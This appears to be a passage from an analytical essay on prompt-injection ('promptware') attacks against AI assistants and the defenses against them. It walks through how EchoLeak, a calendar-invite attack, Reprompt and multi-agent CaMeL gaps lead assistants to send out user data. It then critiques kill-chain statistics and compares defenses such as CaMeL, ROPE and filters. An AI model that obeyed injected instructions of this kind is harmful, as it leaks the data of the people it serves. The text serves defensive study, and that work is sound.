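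*Invitation Is All You Need* offers the opinion that applications built on language models were more vulnerable in early 2025 to promptware than to traditional attacks on a program's memory. Its demonstrations show how little an attacker needed, but not how vulnerable the average application was.

### Remote control of Copilot in January 2026

Reprompt, an attack that the security company Varonis published in January 2026, let the attacker change the instructions after entry, which EchoLeak and the calendar attack did not. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft Copilot that contains the attacker's first instructions in its web address. Copilot then repeatedly fetches further instructions from the attacker's server and keeps sending out data. The attacker can choose each request during the attack, so a safety check applied only to the first prompt misses the later instructions.

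Greshake and colleagues would call this delivery user-driven, because the victim enters the text by clicking. Of the 36 cases, only Reprompt and Rehberger's ChatGPT memory attack have command and control through the model.

### Refusal as a privilege boundary

On an ordinary computer, a privilege is a right that the operating system grants to an account. Nassi and colleagues admit that a model has no such accounts, and instead treat a privilege as something the model can do but has learned to refuse. By this definition, a jailbreak raises the attacker's privileges. The comparison has some merit, since getting past either kind of barrier lets an intruder take further steps.

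But an operating system checks a right in the same way every time, and the intruder's text doesn't influence the check. A model's refusal comes from the same prediction that the attacker is trying to steer. A jailbreak also gives the application no new rights, so if the company's assistant has no payment tool, a jailbreak won't let it make payments.

EchoLeak also worked without a jailbreak in the usual sense. Summarizing internal documents was Copilot's job, so the attacker had no refusal to overcome. Ravia draws the boundary between email from outside the company and data from inside it. He uses the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a user with few rights who runs a program that has many. This is the confused deputy that the British National Cyber Security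 Centre describes, and the term fits the theft of the customer file better than "jailbreak" does.

Nassi and colleagues use one stage, privilege escalation, both for overcoming a model's refusals and for using rights that the attacker lacks. For EchoLeak, their entry for this stage is the automatic mixing of retrieved text with internal data. Of the 33 entries for the stage, only two are labelled as role-play jailbreaks. Twelve are labelled "control bypass", which could include bypassing safeguards in the surrounding software. An analyst who wants to know what failed should record separately whether the attack overcame a refusal and whether the model used rights that the attacker lacked.

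### Stages that overlap

Initial access and privilege escalation are also hard to tell apart. Ten of the 33 entries under privilege escalation are recorded as "instruction override", where the attacker tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Nassi and colleagues use the same technique as an early example of prompt injection, so a single sentence in an email can count as both stages.

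The order is uncertain too. They define initial access as when the instructions enter the model's context. The EchoLeak email and the calendar invitation were already in storage by then, so what they call persistence came before initial access.

The table of cases lists delayed tool use as the privilege escalation in the calendar attack, while the appendix lists the persuasion that changes the assistant's role. Both descriptions are accurate, but two coders might well choose differently. Reprompt counts as persistent, although its foothold lasts only one session and the definition requires it to last across sessions.

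*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) sorts 41 patterns by the mechanism that makes them possible rather than by stage. In one mechanism, a component accepts an earlier component's output without checking it. This can explain how an instruction gets in, survives in stored material, and reaches the next agent, which Nassi and colleagues treat as three stages. A developer could use such a list to find a weakness that matters at several points, but it would not show an investigator what happened first. Schwarz tested models only through text, without tools, so his results concern what models write, not whether an attack on a whole application succeeds.

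Nassi and colleagues reply to such doubts that the chain is a tool for thinking, not a rigid taxonomy. This is a fair answer for a developer planning an application, who can go through the stages and ask whether the assistant has a memory, whether it can contact outside servers, and which other programs it can start. An assistant without any of these gives an intruder less to work with, and it doesn't matter much whether a question belongs under persistence or lateral movement. But Nassi and colleagues also count stages to show that attacks have become more complex, and they need fixed categories to do that.

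### The claimed trend in 36 cases

According to Nassi and colleagues, attacks had two or three stages in 2023 and later routinely had four or more. Their counts of cases with four or more stages are inconsistent, even in the revised version. The abstract gives at least 21, the introduction gives at least 15, and their table of cases contains 22. The figures of 21 and 15 may have been mistakenly taken from the last period, which contains 21 cases, 15 of them with four or more stages.

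| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Average number of stages | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Cases with four or more stages | 0 | 7 (58%) | 15 (71%) |
| Cases with five stages, the maximum | 0 | 3 (25%) | 6 (29%) |

Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 has only three cases. The later increase is small. Randomly dividing the 33 cases since 2024 into groups of 12 and 21 would produce an increase at least as large from the first group to the second about 35 percent of the time.

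It also depends on two decisions about how to classify the steps. One is to count an email or document waiting in storage as persistence. The other is to count an assistant's use of permissions it already has, for example to start Zoom on the same phone, as lateral movement. ATT&CK would not call this lateral movement, because the attack stays on one machine.

| Cases with four or more stages | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 |
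|---|---|---|
| As Nassi and colleagues coded them | 7 of 12 (58%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Without retrieval-dependent persistence | 5 of 12 (42%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Also without lateral movement through existing permissions | 5 of 12 (42%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |

The trend after 2024 disappears under the stricter coding, and a looser coding would weaken the earlier part of the trend. Two of the three cases from 2023 began with a poisoned web page, which also stays in place until an assistant retrieves it. If those pages counted as persistent, as emails do, both cases would have four stages. Neither alternative is correct, but a real trend should hold under either.

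The selection of cases is also a problem. Nassi and colleagues give no rule for choosing the 36 and mention no second coder. Twelve come from Rehberger. Nassi took part in three of the studies, all of which describe five-stage attacks. Most of the 36 are demonstrations, and researchers have little reason to publish another two-stage attack once such attacks are known to work. Published attacks would therefore tend to become more elaborate even if criminals kept using the simplest ones.

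The cases show that longer attacks have become possible. None of the 2023 cases involved an assistant's long-term memory or remote control through the model, and researchers have since demonstrated both on products that people use. Finding out whether ordinary attacks are getting longer would require companies' records of real attacks, including short and unoriginal ones.

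## Choosing where to block when there are many paths

A company rarely has the money to protect every step on every path, so it must choose where a control will help most. In the tree for the customer file, the attacker has three paths: an employee's account (success probability 0.15, cost $500), the web server (0.10, $3,000) and a bribed insider (0.05, $10,000). An attacker who tries all three succeeds with a probability of 0.273.

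### Two controls on the customer-file tree

Suppose the company requires a second factor at login, and this lowers the chance that a phished password works from 0.5 to 0.02. The account path then succeeds with a probability of only 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, and the total risk falls to:

1 − (0.994 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.150

The company could instead install a control on outgoing files, such as software that blocks customer records from leaving the network. The original tree left out the step of getting the file out, but an outsider needs it on both the account path and the web-server path. Suppose the control stops 80 percent of these attempts but doesn't affect the insider, who can carry the file out on paper. The chance that an outsider reaches the file by either path is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.235. A fifth of that is 0.047, so the total risk is:

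1 − (0.953 × 0.95) = 0.095

This assumes that a given attacker either can or can't get past the control, whichever path they use. If the attacker had an independent chance of getting past it on each path, the result would be 0.097.

| Controls | Attacker tries every path | Attacker tries only the likeliest path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.15 (account) |
| Second factor | 0.150 | 0.10 (web server) |
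| Control on outgoing files | 0.095 | 0.05 (insider) |
| Both | 0.070 | 0.05 (insider) |

The second factor lowers the total risk by 0.123 on its own, but by only 0.025 if the company already controls outgoing files. So the company has to recalculate after each purchase instead of ranking its options once and buying them in that order.

### Substitution

The second factor makes the account path 25 times less likely to succeed. But if the attacker picks the path most likely to succeed, the risk falls by only a third, from 0.15 to 0.10, because the attacker switches to the web server. This is called *substitution*, and it affects costs too. If the second factor raises the cost of the login step to $8,000, the cheapest path is the web server at $3,000, and spending more to protect the login doesn't change the cheapest attack.

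The second factor stops some attackers and redirects others, depending on how much the file is worth to them. A thief who could sell the file for $5,000 would give up, because the web server isn't worth attacking for that sum. A competitor who values the file at $100,000 would go on to attack the web server.

Breach statistics make it hard to demonstrate that attackers substitute one path for another. The shift from stolen credentials to exploits in Verizon's data looks like substitution, but changes in the data's contributors and categories may explain part of it.

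### Choke points and cut sets

The control on outgoing files works better than the second factor because it acts at a choke point, a step that several paths share. Compiling code on the victim's machine was a choke point for the Morris worm.

A step is a choke point only for a particular goal. An extortionist who wants to encrypt the customer file can do so on the server without sending it anywhere, so the control on outgoing files would not stop the attack.

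A *cut set* is a set of steps that makes the goal unreachable if the company blocks all of them. It is *minimal* if leaving out any one step would reopen a path. (Engineers who study accidents with fault trees use the term for almost the opposite, a set of failures that together cause the accident.) In the original tree, the company has to block one step on each path. The account path and the web-server path have two steps each and the bribe has one, so there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 minimal cut sets of three steps each:

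- phishing, the web-server flaw and the bribe
- phishing, the connection to the file server and the bribe
- the login, the web-server flaw and the bribe
- the login, the connection to the file server and the bribe

The bribe is in all four minimal cut sets, so a company can't block every path to the goal by protecting only its computers. It also has to stop the bribe from working, for example by requiring a second employee to approve every export of customer records. Adding the outgoing transfer to the tree creates a fifth minimal cut set with only two steps, the transfer and the bribe.

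Blocking a cut set closes every path in the tree only if each control stops its step completely, and a control that stops 80 percent of attempts does not. The smallest set may also cost more to block than a larger one. A big network has too many sets to compare by hand, since ten separate paths of three steps each already give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A cut set also covers only the paths in the tree, so here it would leave the accountant's copy of the file exposed.

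### The defender's matrix

The tree shows which steps to block, but not what kinds of controls are available. To map these out, Hutchins and colleagues combined the seven stages of their kill chain with six actions from US military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. In plainer words, their matrix looks like this:

| Stage | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive |
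|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Analysis of website visits | Firewall rules | | | |
| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | | | |
| Delivery | Watchful user | Proxy filter | Antivirus scan in transit | Delayed delivery | |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Software update | Data execution prevention | | |
| Installation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Confining a program to part of the file system | Antivirus | | |
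| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Deliberately slow connection | Redirection to another address |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | | | Limits on network traffic | Decoy system |

At the exploitation stage, for instance, a software update denies the attacker the step by removing the flaw. Data execution prevention, which keeps a computer from running data as code, interrupts an exploit that has already started. No control appears under "destroy", presumably because a company has no right to damage an attacker's machines.

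Hutchins and colleagues equate a complete matrix with resilience, because an attacker who changes one tool still faces controls at other stages. The empty cells show where a company might add a control. The last row, the only one that applies to the bribed clerk, has no entry under "deny" or "disrupt". Restricting which records one account can open would fill one of those cells.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a modified matrix that drops "destroy" and adds "contain", "respond" and "restore". Restoring a backup helps if the attacker encrypted the customer file, but nothing can make the file secret again once the attacker has copied it.

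### When layers fail together

A full matrix can look safer than it is, because one kind of product may fill several cells. In the table above, five kinds of product fill ten of the 22 cells. If the network intrusion detection system fails, the company loses detection at two stages.

Controls can also fail together because they miss the same attacks. Suppose the company runs two mail filters, and each misses 10 percent of harmful emails. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent get past both. But if the second filter learned from similar examples and misses 80 percent of the harmful emails that get past the first, it only lowers the share that gets through from 10 percent to 8 percent. Schneier and colleagues see the same danger in defenses that require several AI agents to agree before an action goes ahead, since whatever fools one agent may fool the others.

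In the seven-month illustration by Hutchins and colleagues, the attacker changed the packaging and the delivery for the second attempt, and the defenses at both stages failed. The attempt still did not succeed, presumably because the defenders had discovered the exploit during the first attempt and prepared for it. A useful second layer of defense depends on something the attacker hasn't changed.

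### Filtering the input or limiting the application

The company could put a filter at each of the mail assistant's entry points: email, web pages and pasted text. If it later connects the assistant to a calendar, it will need another filter there. Alternatively, it could limit what the assistant can do regardless of what it has read. In all three attacks, the assistant has to open the customer record and send it out, so both steps are choke points.

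Schneier and colleagues rated defenses of both kinds for their promptware kill chain. The ratings are their judgments of the engineering involved, not measurements.

| Defense | Loss of usability | Effort to install | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that looks for injected instructions | Low | Low | High |
| Plan fixed before the model reads outside content | Medium | Medium | Low |
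| Separate processing of instructions and data | High | High | Medium |
| Only the tools needed for the current step | Medium | High | Medium |
| Confirmation by the user | Medium | Medium | Low |

Filters need the most upkeep because attackers keep finding new wordings. A rule that the assistant may send customer records only to addresses inside the company doesn't depend on wording, but it can still have gaps. The EchoLeak attack, for example, sent data out through a permitted Microsoft service.

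User confirmation also doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, but it relies on the employee's attention. It works best when requests are rare and show the detail that matters, such as the outside address the assistant is about to send a file to. An employee who has to approve every email will soon approve them without reading.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses a fixed plan and processes instructions separately from data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send Anna a summary of today's email from a supplier.

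1. A *privileged* model reads the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarized and sends the summary to Anna.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, carries out the program. It stores the email in a variable and never shows the content to the privileged model.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a summary.
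4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The summary inherits its labels from the email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the developer's security policies to the tool, the values and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call.

If the email contains instructions to send the customer file to an outsider, the quarantined model may well try to follow them, but it can only return a misleading summary. The program has no step that opens the customer file, and the email can't add one.

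The labels are needed when the employee's request relies on the email for a detail. If the request is to send the supplier's record "to the address in their message", the program takes the address from text that an attacker may have written. The program then follows the employee's request at every step, and only the address is wrong. A policy can refuse the call because the owner of that address is not allowed to read the record.

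CaMeL resembles the parameterized queries that protect databases, because it fixes the commands before the untrusted data arrives. It does this in the software around the model, so it still works if the model can't tell instructions from data.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control (2025)* presents a related design, FIDES, which labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality. All such designs need someone to supply the labels. The test environment for FIDES had none, so the FIDES developers had to infer them from the tasks. A company would likewise have to work out labels for its own mailboxes and databases.

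### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

That test environment, AgentDojo, simulates office software, a bank, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while "maintaining comparable task performance".

A newer study, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), confirms the security but not the performance. It tested ten defenses with five models on 57 of the tasks, using attacks that a program revised based on how often they succeeded. In the table, the values without a defense are totals calculated from the study's results for each group of tasks.

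| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

On average, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks from 73 to 37 percent. It still looks worthwhile for GPT-4o-mini if the assistant handles confidential files, since more than half of the attacks would otherwise succeed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL prevented only five of 389 attacks and kept the model from completing three tasks in ten. A company might still accept that loss if a single leaked file would ruin it, because the model tends to resist attacks on its own but isn't guaranteed to.

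Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, a defense that checks only whether sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, come from the user. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 59.6 percent of the tasks, and 4.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. This may be a better compromise for many companies, but Ma and several of his coauthors developed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

One reason CaMeL completes fewer tasks is that its privileged model must write code to process a tool's output before anyone has seen it. An ordinary agent can look at the output first and adjust. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore added a description of the output format to every tool. They tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points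 across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Better models may thus lose less, but the two tests are not directly comparable. They used different tasks and models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without security policies, while Ma and colleagues used the policies of CaMeL's developers. Without policies, the interpreter refuses calls for fewer reasons, and the false-address attack would succeed.

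### A gap between protected agents

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several protected agents work together. In their demonstration, an orchestrator asks one agent for data on job applicants, then asks another to send a summary to a colleague. The database contains an attacker's instruction, which CaMeL keeps away from the privileged models of the database agent and the orchestrator. But the orchestrator puts the summary, which includes the instruction, into its message to the sending agent, and that agent treats the message as a trusted request from its user. The sending agent's privileged model reads the instruction and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker.

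They also prove that any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data has this weakness: some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes that users can ask for any tool's output to be included in a message to another agent, which is normal in such systems.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction but not the data, and the interpreter rejects any message whose instruction depends on a tool's output.

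They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, with 949 attacks per model.

| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The gap between protected agents rarely mattered in this test. The 12.9 percent comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues say may reflect the attacks tested rather than immunity to stronger ones. Multi-CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks calls for the same caution, although its design also supports the result. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed by a further 3.2 points on average.

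### The case for filters

Filters that stop a fixed set of known attacks often stop far fewer attacks when the attacker can adapt to the filter. They are still worth having, because many attackers reuse existing attacks. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a filter called DataFilter cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o-mini from 58.6 to 12.6 percent, while the share of completed tasks fell only from 66.7 to 64.9 percent. A company can add such a filter without redesigning its assistant.

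Some filters interfere more with the assistant's work. PIGuard stopped the standard attack completely on all five models, but it also removed harmless text that the assistant needed, and GPT-4o-mini completed only 43.9 percent of the tasks.

A filter and a restriction also work well together because they tend to fail for different reasons. A new wording might get past the filter, but it doesn't change which addresses the assistant is allowed to write to. Two filters would be more likely to miss the same email.

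### The limits of restriction

Restrictions work worst when the user's request is vague. For example, an employee may ask the assistant to do everything on a to-do list, but a privileged model that isn't allowed to read the list can't plan the work. Ma and colleagues found that two other restrictive defenses, Progent and DRIFT, often limited the assistant to read-only tools for such requests. This left an attacker able to change very little, but it also prevented the assistant from doing the work.

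The most extreme result comes from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. According to Ma and colleagues, its developers reported that CaMeL let no attacks succeed and completed no tasks with any model they tested. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the test because CaMeL would need extensive new policies for those tasks. The results may therefore partly reflect missing policies, but a company using CaMeL would also have to write its own.

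An attacker can also do harm without adding a step to the permitted plan, by influencing which of its steps the agent carries out. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan has to include branches for what the agent might see, and an attacker can use a fake button to make the agent take a dangerous branch. The paper calls this *branch steering*. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes tighter limits on the requests an agent may send, but leaves open how to check the meaning of free text or the harmful effects of a valid request. For example, if the assistant may write to customers, a rule about addresses won't stop it from sending them false information.

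Some rules also concern a whole series of actions, but CaMeL's policies check one call at a time. For example, the company might want every customer record that the assistant opens to end up in an access report. No single call violates this rule, because the assistant could still write the report later. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs, using a model checker, the kind of tool Sheyner and colleagues used to search networks for attack paths. If the checker finds a path through the program that breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and can write a new plan. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops.

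The hardest cases are those in which the untrusted text contains information the task requires. One of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file, which also contains the account number. If the policy blocks every account number from a file, the assistant can't pay bills, but if it allows them, an attacker who can change the file can redirect the payment. The company could let the assistant pay only accounts it has paid before, and have an employee check each new account number with the supplier by phone.
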